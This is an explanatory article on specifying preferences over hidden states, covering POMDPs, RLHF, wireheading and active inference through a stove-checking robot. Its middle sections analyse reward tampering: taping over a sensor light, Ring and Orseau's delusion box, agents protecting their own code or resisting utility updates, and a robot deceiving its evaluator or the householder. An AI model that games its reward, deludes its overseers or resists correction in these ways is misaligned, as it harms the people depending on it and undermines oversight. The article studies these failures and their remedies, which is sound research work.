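# Specifying human preferences over partly hidden environment states, and whether language models can supply them

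## States, observations, beliefs and preferences

Preference specification means telling an artificial agent which outcomes people want. The agent might be a robot, a game-playing program or a software assistant, and the instruction might be a formula, a piece of code, a set of examples or an English sentence. People's preferences are mostly about the state of the world, but the agent has only its sensor readings, and the person checking its work often has only a recording or a log file. This makes it harder to write down what people want and to tell whether they got it.

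Suppose a household robot's only duty is to make sure the stove is off when the family goes out. The robot can't sense the burner directly, but it has a camera pointed at a small indicator light on the front of the stove. The light is usually right, though it is sometimes dark when the burner is hot or lit when the burner is cold. The family cares about the state of the burner, not the light, but the robot can observe only the light.

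### The stove as a decision problem

The *state* is the full condition of the environment at one moment, including the parts nobody sees. The stove example needs only two states, burner on and burner off, though a more careful model could include the condition of the bulb. An *observation* is what an agent or a person receives from the environment. The same observation may fit several states. If the stove's light is unlit, for example, the burner may be off, or it may be on with a broken bulb.

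The standard model of acting on observations of a hidden state is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, build it from these parts:

- a set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations;
- a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action;
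- an observation model, which gives the probability of each observation in the state that the agent has just reached;
- a reward function and a discount factor (both explained below);
- a starting distribution over states and, for tasks that end, a number of steps.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the agent can read the state directly, the model needs no separate observations and is an ordinary Markov decision process. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions.

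A POMDP policy cannot take the state as its input, because the agent does not have it. It takes a *belief*: a probability distribution over states, given the observations and actions so far. Lauri and colleagues point out that the belief keeps everything in the history that matters for acting, and that it stays the same size while the history grows. After each action a and new observation o, the agent revises its belief b by Bayes' rule:

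b′(s′) = [ P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) ] / P(o | b, a)

The sum is the predicted probability of the next state s′, given the old belief and the action. The factor in front of it weights that prediction by how probable the observation is in s′. The denominator is the overall probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the family leaves the burner on one time in five, so the robot starts with a belief of 0.2 that it is on, and the light shows the burner's true condition with probability 0.9. Looking at the stove does not change it, so the belief stays at 0.2 after the prediction step. The light is dark either because the burner is on and the light is wrong (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02) or because the burner is off and the light is right (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72). The chance that the burner is on when the light is dark is therefore 0.02 / 0.74,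 or 0.027. When the light is lit, the products are 0.18 for a burner that is on and 0.08 for one that is off, so the chance that it is on is 0.18 / 0.26, or 0.692. Although the light is right nine times in ten, about three in ten lit lights are false alarms, because the burner is usually off.

A second reading helps only if the light's errors are independent, in which case two dark readings lower the chance to 0.003. If the bulb has burnt out, the robot learns nothing from the second reading, which is why the state should include the bulb's condition.

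The same observation can also leave the agent with different beliefs. On a morning when somebody has cooked breakfast, the agent might start with a 0.6 belief that the burner is hot, and seeing a dark light would lower it to 0.143. On an ordinary day, the same dark light would leave a belief of 0.027. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) argues against reward models that use only the current observation, because two histories can end in the same observation but have different expected rewards.

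All of this assumes that the agent has the right probabilities. If the light is right only 70% of the time, the chance that the burner is on when the light is dark is 0.097, more than three times what the robot computed. Zolnouri and Cayci study such errors when the agent has learned its model from data, so that each update adds a small error. They prove that the expected error in the belief stays bounded over time if, roughly, different states lead to overlapping futures and overlapping observations. The stove fails this condition because a burner stays on until someone turns it off, so "on" and "off" have no common future while the robot only watches. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the robot's errors may not grow. However, the guarantee doesn't cover even this simple hidden state.

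### Reward, return and specification

*Reward* is the number that a reward function gives to a state or step. Let a step with the burner on and the robot doing nothing have a reward of −10, let walking over to switch the stove off have a reward of −0.5 whether or not the burner was on, and let everything else have 0. The robot cannot look up which of these rewards it is about to get, so it averages them over its belief:

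R(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a)

When the light is on, doing nothing has an expected reward of −6.92, so the robot should walk over. When the light is off, doing nothing has an expected reward of −0.27, which is better than the −0.5 for walking over, so the robot should stay where it is. The better action changes when the robot's belief that the burner is on reaches 0.05. The preference is about the burner, and the light is only evidence of the burner's state. A reward function that penalised a lit light would produce much the same behaviour in this kitchen until the robot discovered that it could also avoid the penalty by covering the light with tape.

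Sometimes the best action is to gather more information. Lauri and colleagues illustrate this with a classic problem in which an agent faces two doors, one hiding a treasure (reward 10) and the other a tiger (reward −100). Listening has a reward of −1 and indicates the correct side with probability 0.85. Opening a door at random has an expected reward of −45. After one listen, opening the door more likely to hide the treasure still has an expected reward of −6.5. After two listens that agree, the agent believes with probability 0.97 that the treasure is behind that door, and the expected reward for opening it rises to about +6.7.

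Tasks usually last more than one step, and *return* is the sum of reward over a whole *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish:

G = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If ignoring a hot burner gives a reward of −10 at each step, three steps with γ = 0.9 give a return of −10 − 9 − 8.1 = −27.1. In reinforcement learning, an agent finds a policy with a high expected return through trial and error.

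The reward function for the stove is a *specification*, which is any explicit or learned object that defines which outcomes people want. Other examples are a goal, a target distribution over outcomes, a piece of reward code, a learned reward model and a written instruction. A stove with two states is easy to specify, but most things are not. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what a suitable reward function would be for a robot that helps people around the house. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. They add that the reward function has to be a function of the robot's sensors, which is the same problem as with the stove. Mistakes in a specification are serious because the agent optimises whatever specification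 it gets. Achieving a high score without the intended outcome is usually called *reward hacking*.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

People who cannot write a reward function can often say which of two attempts was better. *Pairwise preference data* consists of these judgments, each recorded as two trajectories, A and B, and a label for the one that the person, called the *evaluator*, chose.

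To get from choices to numbers, researchers need a model of how people choose, and nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance of choosing A over B a logistic function of the difference in return:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G(A) − G(B))))

Under this model, the evaluator chooses each of two trajectories with probability 0.5 if their returns are equal. Suppose that in trajectory A the burner was off and the robot left it alone (return 0), and in trajectory B the robot walked over and switched the burner off (return −0.5). The evaluator then chooses A with probability 0.62, a mild, noisy preference. If the alternative to A is instead a trajectory in which the robot ignored a hot burner for one step (return −10), the evaluator is almost certain to choose A.

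People don't choose with that near-certainty, since they sometimes press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are uniformly random, which caps the probability of choosing the better option at 0.95 however large the difference. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) multiply the difference by a factor β, which represents how consistently the evaluator chooses. They acknowledge that this model of human choice is false in practice, but keep it as an optimistic assumption because they expect real evaluators to cause at least as much trouble.

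Because the model's logistic function is invertible, each choice probability determines a difference in return, and enough of these differences determine the return of every trajectory up to a single added constant. The constant does not change which policy is best. Lang and colleagues take this result from earlier work and stress that it assumes the evaluator sees the full state.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an evaluator compares pairs of recordings of an agent's behaviour. A learning algorithm fits a reward model to those comparisons, usually by choosing the model that makes the evaluator's answers most probable. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent to maximise the return the reward model predicts, and the cycle can repeat with new recordings.

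The method takes little human time, which explains much of its success. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors clips of one to two seconds from Atari games and simulated robots. The contractors took three to five seconds per answer on average, and between 30 minutes and 5 hours per task. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned a backflip from about 900 yes-or-no judgments, which took less than an hour of an evaluator's time. The researchers, who were judging their own method, also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and found the result a lot less elegant.

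### Two things that go by the name "latent"

In statistics, a *latent variable* is a quantity in a model that we infer rather than observe directly. The term applies to two different things in this subject, and it is easy to mistake a paper about one for a paper about the other.

Whether the burner is on is a latent variable of the environment, and the family's wish that it be off is a preference about that variable. The wish itself need not be hidden, since the family may have written it on the fridge.

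A *latent preference* is a preference that a person hasn't stated, so the preference itself is the hidden quantity. Suppose the robot is at the shops with the family's bags when it begins to wonder whether the stove is off. Some people would be grateful if it went back to check and others would be annoyed, and the robot doesn't know which kind it works for. It could know every fact about the kitchen and still not know whether the family would want it to go back. Christiano and colleagues use "latent" in this sense when they treat the reward function as a "latent factor" behind the evaluator's judgments.

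Bayes' rule also works for latent preferences, with choices as the evidence instead of sensor readings. Suppose going back has a return 2 higher than carrying on for an anxious householder and 1 lower for a relaxed one, and the robot starts by assigning equal probability to the two types. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an anxious householder chooses "go back" with probability 0.88 and a relaxed one with probability 0.27. If the householder chooses "go back" once, the robot's probability that the householder is anxious rises from 0.5 to 0.77.

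States and preferences are harder to separate when the environment contains people. In the online shop that Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) use as a running example in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, the state can include a customer's willingness to shop. Zolnouri and Cayci use the example of a chatbot that cannot access its user's goals and feelings, which they treat as part of the hidden environment state. They contrast this with a 2024 model by Kausik and colleagues, in which the environment is visible but the evaluator's feedback depends on a hidden inner condition. Lang and colleagues liken that condition to an emotional state. A practical way to distinguish states from preferences is to ask what evidence would settle the question. For example, holding a hand over the burner would show whether it is on, but no sensor on the stove would show how much the family minds turning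 back.

### Two observers

The agent and the evaluator may each have a partial view of the state, and a limit on one implies nothing about the other. In the POMDPs of the robotics literature, the agent sees little of the state, the reward function is defined on the true state, and there is no evaluator. Lang and colleagues study the reverse case, in which the agent sees the whole state and the evaluator compares observations. Zolnouri and Cayci give the learning system noisy observations and assume that the evaluator's choices follow the beliefs a correct model would produce. In Christiano and colleagues' formulation, the learned reward is a function of observations and actions, with no separate hidden state for the evaluator to be wrong about.

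The householder, at her office, might get a phone video of the robot leaving the kitchen, with the stove out of the frame. The robot has seen a light on and believes with probability 0.692 that the burner is on, while she still puts the probability at 0.2. If she now rates the robot's decision to leave, her rating will reflect her own belief, and RLHF will build that belief into the reward model. A better camera on the robot would improve its belief but not hers. Her limited view is a more awkward problem than the robot's because it affects the specification itself, and an agent can learn to exploit it. An OpenAI robot, for example, learned to hold its hand between the camera and an object so that it seemed to be grasping the object.

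### Language models as writer, judge and stand-in

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict what comes next from a very large body of text, and that its developers have then trained further to follow instructions. Kaufmann and colleagues credit RLHF with a decisive role in this further training. A vision-language model also takes images, and sometimes video. Because the training text contains a great deal about kitchens, accidents and what annoys people, researchers have proposed using such models for three jobs that a person would otherwise do. The *writer* turns "make sure the stove's off when we leave" into a goal or reward code, and has to identify the burner, rather than the light, as what matters. The *judge* scores states, recordings or trajectories in place of an evaluator. The *stand-in* answers as the householder would, including on matters she has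 never mentioned to anyone, such as the trip back from the shops. These models are still limited by what they can observe. With the probabilities above, a judge that gets only a photograph of the dark light can do no better than the robot's own 0.027.

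## Deciding what the preference is about: observations, beliefs or hidden states

Writing a reward function for the stove requires first choosing its input. The light is the obvious choice because the robot can read it. The input could also be the robot's belief about the burner, or the burner itself, or at least whichever variable represents the burner in the robot's learned model of the kitchen. These inputs would usually lead to the same behaviour, but they can lead to different behaviour when the light is wrong and, more seriously, when the robot can interfere with the light.

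### What each choice needs

A reward on observations is the simplest option. The robot computes r(o, a) from the current reading and action, without a transition model or Bayes' rule, and anyone with the log file can check the result. People can also give such rewards without writing anything down. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the user of a reinforcement learning agent only has to give reward in proportion to her satisfaction. A utility function on states (*utility* plays the role of reward in this literature) has to be written by hand, in terms of the agent's representation of the world. If that representation is in a neural network, the designer may not be able to read it.

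Expected reward under the belief, written r_b(b, a), uses the average from the stove example as the reward. The designer scores the burners, and the belief supplies the probabilities for averaging those scores. This requires a list of possible states and a model accurate enough to get the probabilities right.

The list has only two entries for a stove, but nobody can write it in advance for a whole house, and a capable robot will learn a model with variables that its designer didn't choose. Defining utility on the states of the learned model suits this case. The designer supplies a description such as "the burner is off", and the robot finds the variable in its model that fits. The calculation is then the same as for r_b. Matching the description to a variable is the extra step, and it can fail if the robot's variables don't correspond to human concepts.

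### Equal observations, different histories

The simplest objection to scoring observations is that, even without cheating, the same observation can go with different beliefs, as the breakfast example showed. Zolnouri and Cayci call this *state aliasing* and attribute it to treating a noisy observation as the true state.

Suppose the reward is 1 if the burner is off and 0 if it is on. Turning the knob always turns the burner off but subtracts 0.05 from the reward, while waiting subtracts nothing. (These numbers replace the −10 and −0.5 used earlier.) On an ordinary day, when the light is dark, the probability that the burner is off is 0.973. The expected reward is then 0.973 for waiting and 0.95 for turning the knob, so the robot should wait. After the cooked breakfast, the probability is only 0.857, so the robot should turn the knob.

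A reward model that takes only the current light and action has to give "dark light, waited" the same number on both mornings. That number can't be right for both, and more human comparisons won't help, because the model's input is identical in the two cases. A reward based on the whole history of observations and actions would avoid the problem, since the history includes the breakfast. A reward based on the belief would also avoid it.

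Using beliefs also brings in the errors of the learned model. Zolnouri and Cayci trace these errors from the beliefs to the features of the trajectories that people compare, and then to the learned reward. Their bound on the final error has one term that shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, another that depends on the model's accuracy, and a third from a correction that keeps the estimate stable when the comparisons are too alike. An engineer with a bad model of the kitchen therefore can't make up for it by hiring more evaluators. For this reason, Zolnouri and Cayci claim only a potential advantage for beliefs over raw observations.

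### Taping over the light

The robot now also has a roll of tape. Covering the light carries a penalty of 0.01 and makes it look dark whether or not the burner is on. As before, the robot starts with a belief of 0.2 that the burner is on, and the uncovered light is correct nine times in ten. The robot chooses one action before looking at the light.

| Action | Reward of 1 for a dark light | Expected reward of 1 for a burner that is off |
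|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Turn the knob | 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 |
| Tape over the light | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 | 0.80 − 0.01 = 0.79 |

Tape ranks first under the reward on the light and last under the reward on the burner. The margin in the first column is large partly because the light still gives a false alarm one time in ten after the robot turns the knob, which lowers the reward for turning it. Tape removes the false alarms along with the true ones. The robot would go back to the knob only if the penalty for using tape were more than 0.15.

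*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives this problem a general form. A reward function relies on an assumed relationship between its observations and the features of the state that matter, written O(S; Θ), where S is the state and Θ describes how the observation depends on it. The designer hopes that the agent will raise its reward by changing S, but the tape changes Θ instead. An agent can also game a reward while its sensors remain accurate. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, mention a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, for which driving in circles is optimal.

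### Why the tape earns nothing under the robot's own belief

A robot that knows it has taped the light learns nothing from seeing it dark. With the tape on, a dark light has probability 1 whether the burner is on or off, so the observation factor cancels in Bayes' rule. The belief stays at 0.2, and the robot has lost 0.01 without gaining anything.

This holds for any action that changes only what the robot sees. If the robot's model is correct, its belief after a reading will on average equal its belief before, so it can't expect looking to make it more confident that the burner is off. Suppose it waits and looks. The light is dark with probability 0.74, which raises the probability that the burner is off to 0.973, and lit with probability 0.26, which lowers it to 0.308. The weighted average is 0.80, the same as before the robot looked.

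The robot can, however, plan to use what it learns from the light, and this gives it a positive reason to leave the light alone. If it can look before acting, it waits when the light is dark and turns the knob when the light is lit, which earns 0.72 + 0.26 × 0.95 = 0.967 on average. Turning the knob without looking earns 0.95. If the robot tapes over the light, its best remaining option is to turn the knob, which earns 0.94.

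A set of lecture slides from George Mason University addresses whether it is delusional to reward an agent for believing that things are fine. According to the slides, the method works only because the belief updates use a correct observation and transition model.

Suppose the robot's model doesn't include tape. The robot treats a taped light as an ordinary dark light and computes a 0.973 chance that the burner is off. Taping now scores 0.963, which beats the knob. A robot that planned with this faulty model wouldn't foresee the gain, since it wouldn't know that tape makes lights dark. A robot that learned by trial and error, with r_b as its reward, would discover taping by chance and keep doing it. The robot only has to assign a probability of about 0.06 to the tape having covered the light for the knob to score highest again. But if the knob is out of reach and the alternative is waiting,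 taping scores higher until the robot is about 92% sure that the light is covered.

The protection also assumes that nobody manipulates the inference. The robot's memory stores both the belief and the record that the robot used the tape. If the robot can delete that record, the next dark light raises its belief as if it had never used the tape, even with a perfect model. If it can write to the memory directly, it can raise the belief without the tape.

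### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau study the same temptation for idealised agents with unlimited computing power. They base their agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its history. They add a *delusion box*, a mechanism that lets the agent choose a function d and receive d(o) in place of the true observation o. The box initially leaves observations unchanged. They ask which agents would use the box after discovering it.

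They compare four agents that differ in their utility and in how they weight the future:

- A reinforcement learning agent gets its reward as part of its observation.
- A goal-seeking agent has a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal.
- A prediction-seeking agent has a utility of 1 whenever it predicts its next observation correctly.
- A knowledge-seeking agent has a higher utility the more possible environments it has ruled out.

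Their argument for the reinforcement learning agent takes a few lines. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least P, because the agent can set its reward to 1 if the box is there. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P). The first exceeds the second once

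P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that expects a reward of 0.85 from honest work will therefore use the box by the time its probability P reaches 0.87. More exploration can raise P as close to 1 as the agent needs, so a high reward from honest work only delays the switch.

The goal-seeker uses the box too, because its utility favours short histories and faking the right observations takes fewer steps than getting them from the real environment. The prediction-seeker programs the box to show something predictable. Only the knowledge-seeker avoids the box, since it learns nothing from a display it programmed itself.

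The problem gets worse when the environment can rewrite the agent's program. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case, the optimal reinforcement learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its own code intact. A machine rewarded for a dark light would then protect its tape, because once the reward is fixed at its maximum, the machine can lose only the ability to keep it there.

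They describe most of these results as "statements" with "arguments", not theorems with proofs, and the agents can't be built. The result for the knowledge-seeker covers only a version that already knows its true environment. But the reinforcement learning argument assumes only an agent that maximises its displayed reward, a way of changing the display, and enough experience to know about it. The knowledge-seeker's immunity does little to help the family, because nothing in its utility favours a burner that is off.

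### Utility on a learned model

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replies that these agents go wrong because their utility depends on observations alone. He defines utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model q of its environment from its history h of actions and observations. It then averages a utility function over the hidden state histories z that the model allows:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z)

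Hibbard's main example has three hidden true-or-false variables that move through a repeating pattern, with a 1% chance at each step that one of them flips. The agent sees two of the three. It gets a utility of 1 whenever its action matches the one it can't see, and it has a switch that replaces its observations with values it chooses. By watching the two visible variables, the agent can work out the hidden one about 99% of the time. With the switch on, it can only guess, and is right 50% of the time. He proves that the agent leaves the switch off. In a second example, the agent has to predict a visible variable that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random one. The agent scores 0.875 with honest observation and 0.5 with self-delusion.

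In both cases the agent needs accurate beliefs to choose well, just as the stove robot earns 0.967 with a working light and 0.94 without one. Hibbard notes, however, that in a fully deterministic environment an agent with an accurate model no longer needs its observations, so it has no reason to protect them. Such an agent also has no reason to falsify them.

The formula only works if the history includes the agent's actions. A taped stove and a working one can produce the same run of dark readings, and only the record of the taping distinguishes them. Hibbard's result doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau's because their goal-seeking utility leaves out the actions.

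Hibbard acknowledges that he shows only that two particular agents avoid deluding themselves, not that a broad class of agents does. He also notes that the utility function starts as a description, which may match nothing in the learned model or several things. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. He accepts that the method is impossible when the designer knows nothing about the environment, but argues that a utility function on observations would be no better in that case, because the designer wouldn't know which observations to want.

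Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, also concedes that errors in the model become errors in the utility. If he modelled a pistol on a table as a hair dryer, he might shoot himself trying to dry his hair. He argues in defence that an agent with a bad model will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading, the usual name for an agent stimulating its own reward. The term comes from a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a lever to send current into their brains.

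That is true of the pistol, but the problem remains. An agent that tries many actions and keeps the high-scoring ones selects for errors in its model that raise its score. The stove robot does this when its model leaves out tape and the score for taping rises from 0.79 to 0.963. Such an error harms the family without lowering the robot's score, so the score doesn't show that anything is wrong.

Correcting the model over time raises a further difficulty. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, observes that a better model should bring a better utility function, since the first version only approximates what the designers meant. However, the agent chooses its actions using its current utility function, and preventing the update may score highest under that function. One of his remedies uses two systems. The first observes and builds the model without acting, and the second acts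 only after the designers have decided that the model is good enough.

People are part of the state too, so if the utility is high when the family approves, the robot can raise it by changing the family. Hibbard proposes that the system use a model of the people as they are now to rate the future, and ignore the opinions they hold by then. The robot can't improve that score by altering anyone, but it now relies on having an accurate model of people as well as of stoves.

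### Learning the utility from a reward that the agent can corrupt

Hibbard's approach requires someone to write the utility function. Everitt and Hutter try to keep the convenience of giving rewards while removing the agent's incentive to corrupt them. In their *value reinforcement learning*, the agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function. A person sees the state and issues a true reward, which passes through a delusion function before reaching the agent. The delusion function is part of the state, and the agent may have altered it.

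Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a further rule, an agent that treats reward as evidence still values its actions exactly as an ordinary reinforcement learning agent does. After the agent receives a reward r in state s, the only utility functions that remain possible are those that give s the value r, so the expected utility is r, however the agent obtained the reward.

They illustrate this with a chess program that is unsure what its owner wants. It gives a probability of 2/3 to a utility function that scores a loss as −1, and 1/3 to a perverse one that scores a loss as +1. Losing has an expected utility of −1/3, and a neutral position is worth 0 under both functions, so the program should avoid losing. But the program can tamper with the evidence about what its owner wants. If it loses on purpose and sets its reward sensor to 1, it becomes certain that the perverse function is the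 right one and values the loss at 1.

Their remedy is a constraint on actions. The agent keeps one distribution, B, for the reward it expects to see in each state, and another, C, for the reward that the utility functions it thinks plausible would give. It may take an action only if the two agree in every state that the action might lead to:

B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r

A sensor stuck at 1 fails this test, because B makes a reward of 1 certain and C doesn't. For the permitted actions, Everitt and Hutter prove that the value reduces to

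V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

where the sum runs over states and utility functions. The observed reward has dropped out. The agent still learns from the rewards that arrive, but it can't choose an action in order to be persuaded of something convenient. The attraction for a designer is that she doesn't have to list the actions that count as tampering. In a toy simulation with 20 states and 10 possible utility functions, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent always chose a state with its sensor stuck at the maximum. Under most settings, the constraint left the new agent only states with an honest sensor.

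The proof covers one action and one reward. It also assumes that B and C agree whenever the sensor is accurate. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to build such a pair in general, but their most practical suggestion is to derive C from a few states where the designer is certain the sensor is intact.

The stove example shows how demanding the assumption is. If the robot's reward came through the light, the light would be wrong one time in ten even if nobody had tampered with it. After any action, including turning the knob, the robot might be in a state where the expected reward differs from the deserved reward. Read literally, the rule would forbid every action. Everitt and Hutter ask whether approximate agreement would be enough, but they leave the question open.

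They also describe a utility function that the constraint can't handle, one that values the displayed reward itself. It fits every reward the agent receives, accurate or not, so no evidence counts against it. The designer has to exclude it from the start or give it a very low prior probability, which means deciding in advance that the preference is about the burner rather than the light.

### Wanting to be sure

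Although r_b takes a belief as its input, it isn't a preference about beliefs. It is linear, so its value at a 50% chance of a hot burner is halfway between its values at 0% and 100%. Under this formula, a reading that the robot can't act on is worth nothing, because the average stays at 0.80. Some families would pay to know whether the stove is on even from an aeroplane, where they can't do anything about it, but no reward that is linear in the belief can express that preference.

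A *ρ-POMDP* allows the reward to be any function of the belief. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (2026) gives the example of the distance between the belief and a uniform distribution, summed over states. At the robot's starting belief of 0.2 and 0.8, this distance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. It rises to 0.946 if the light is dark and falls to 0.385 if it is lit, for an average of 0.80. Looking once therefore raises the expected reward by 0.2, even if the robot cannot act on what it learns.

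Covering the light would lose that 0.2, so a reward for being sure also discourages tampering, again provided that the model is correct. Negating the reward makes it favour uncertainty, and covering the light becomes the intended behaviour. Rewarding uncertainty can be useful for privacy. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) includes tasks that trade gathering information against preserving privacy, as well as a reward for locating a visitor with more than a set probability.

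A reward for certainty alone is the same whether a kitchen burner is certainly on or certainly off, so designers can combine it with a reward for the state. *No Compromise in Solution Quality* (2023) uses a weighted sum, with weight 1 − λ on the expected state reward and λ on an information reward, such as the information gained from the latest observation. To choose λ, someone has to decide how much risk of a hot burner the family would accept in exchange for knowing whether it is on.

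When a householder says she wants to be sure the stove is off, though, she usually means that *she* wants to be sure. The robot may be 0.997 confident that it is off while she, at her office, is only 0.80 confident, and rewarding the robot's belief doesn't make her more confident. Her confidence is part of the hidden state, like the burner. A robot rewarded only for her confidence could message her that the stove is off without checking, just as it could deceive an evaluator. The specification therefore has to require both that she is confident and that the burner is off.

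## Choosing a form for the specification

Suppose the family has decided that its preference is about the burner itself. The designer still has to put that preference in a form the robot can use. This could be a reward function, a distribution of outcomes for the robot to match, rules with probability thresholds, a chart of the task's stages, a list of weighted features, or just the sentence "leave with the stove off".

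The examples below keep the earlier numbers. The outcome is worth 1 if the burner is off and 0 if it is left on. Turning the knob always works and subtracts 0.05 from that value. The robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that the burner is on, which falls to 0.027 if the light is off and rises to 0.692 if the light is on.

### A distribution to match

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which agents act to make outcomes match a distribution that they prefer. The designer writes this preference distribution, P\*. For each plan, the agent predicts a distribution Q over the states that the plan would lead to, and measures how far Q is from P\*:

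risk = Σₛ Q(s) ln [ Q(s) / P\*(s) ]

This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same. The agent prefers plans with low risk, and other terms in its objective favour plans that help it learn about its environment.

A designer might give "burner off" a probability of 0.99. If the robot waits, it predicts 0.8 for off and 0.2 for on, and the risk is 0.43. Turning the knob lowers the risk to 0.01, so the robot does that. A distribution over the burner alone cannot represent the 0.05 penalty for turning the knob. To include it, the designer would have to make the robot's effort one of the outcomes.

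P\* can also cover observations, and researchers often define it that way when the agent can't see the state. Taping over the light then becomes a problem again. If P\* gives "dark light" a probability of 0.99, taping over the light has a risk of 0.01 and turning the knob a risk of 0.14, because a working light still gives false alarms. Lowering the target to 0.90 only partly fixes this. A working light over a cold burner is dark 90% of the time, so turning the knob now matches the target perfectly, and always taping the light no longer does. But a robot that taped the light at random 62% of the time, and otherwise did nothing, would match the target just as well as one that turned the knob.

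### When a log preference is a reward

Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, turn a utility function into a preference distribution by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. Adding a factor β for how strongly the agent cares, this gives

P\*(s) = exp(β R(s)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The logarithm of P\* is then β times the reward minus a constant, so a designer can read a reward as a log preference and the other way round. However, as Sajid and colleagues point out, matching a distribution isn't the same as maximising a reward. A maximiser tries to spend all its time in the best state, while a matcher spends time in each state in proportion to its preferred probability.

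Substituting this P\* into the formula for risk makes the difference explicit:

risk = −β × (expected reward) − (entropy of Q) + constant

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. Minimising risk therefore ranks plans exactly as expected reward does if they all leave the agent equally uncertain, and almost the same way if β is large enough to make differences in entropy negligible. Otherwise, minimising risk also favours plans that leave the agent more uncertain.

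For the stove, this can reverse the decision. With rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 1, P\* gives "off" a probability of only 0.73. Waiting leaves a 0.8 chance that the burner is off and has a risk of 0.013. Turning the knob makes "off" certain and has a risk of 0.313, because 1 is further from 0.73 than 0.8 is. The robot would leave the burner alone even if turning the knob carried no penalty. For the robot to turn the knob before looking at the light, the designer has to give "off" a probability above about 0.92.

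### Soft goals, hard goals and goal shaping

Little research has examined how to write P\*. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) compares hard and soft goals, each with and without goal shaping. A *hard* goal puts almost all the probability on one state, while a *soft* goal spreads it over several, in this paper according to their distance from the goal. With *goal shaping*, the designer writes a separate distribution for each time step, and together these trace a route. Without it, the same distribution applies at every step.

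The agents started in one corner of a 3×3 grid and had to reach the opposite corner in four moves. Only 6 of the 256 possible plans do this. Ten agents of each kind had 200 episodes to learn where each move leads. They always knew which square they were in, so the experiment concerns the form of the preference and not hidden states.

All ten agents with hard goals and shaping reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents with soft goals and shaping learned more slowly and sometimes failed even late in training. Without shaping, success fell sharply around episode 50, then recovered to at least 60% of agents in most episodes. Among the unshaped agents, those with soft goals scored slightly higher on a measure of time spent at the goal (15% to 14.2%), but that gap is too small to mean much with ten agents of each kind. The unshaped agents learned more about the grid than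 the shaped ones and found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that this would help if something blocked a route, but they didn't test it.

The failures without shaping come from the entropy term, which gives plans credit for uncertainty. Suppose P\* gives the goal square 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. A well-rehearsed plan that reaches the goal on the fourth move has a total risk of 13.9, because the agent is certain that the first three moves end in other squares. A plan the agent has hardly tried, for which it considers every square equally likely at every step, has a total risk of only 7.6, so it looks better. Without the entropy term, the untried plan would score 16.4 and the good plan would rank higher. Other terms in the agents' calculations partly corrected the error, as did choosing the move with the most support across all plans. A household robot with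 the same bias would underrate the danger of plans whose results it can't predict.

Goal shaping avoids the problem, but someone has to write out the route, for example in the kitchen by the first minute, at the knob by the second, and at the front door by the third. *On Efficient Computation in Active Inference* (Paul, Sajid and colleagues, 2023) lists the difficulty of specifying the target distribution among the main obstacles to using active inference. It presents a planner that works backwards from the end of the task, so that the designer only has to name the final state, and demonstrates it on grid worlds.

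An agent can also learn P\* from its own experience, coming to prefer the outcomes it has found it can reach. Sajid and colleagues present this as an advantage when no reward is available, but they concede that the result may look perverse when judged by reward. A robot that came to prefer hot burners because it was used to them would be no use to the family.

### Rules with thresholds on the belief

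For a single decision about the stove, the designer can skip the distribution and work out what the robot should do at each belief. Let b be the probability that the burner is on. Waiting has an expected reward of 1 − b, and turning the knob has a reward of 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. The robot should turn the knob when

0.95 > 1 − b, that is, when b > 0.05

So the robot turns the knob after a lit light (0.692) and leaves after a dark one (0.027).

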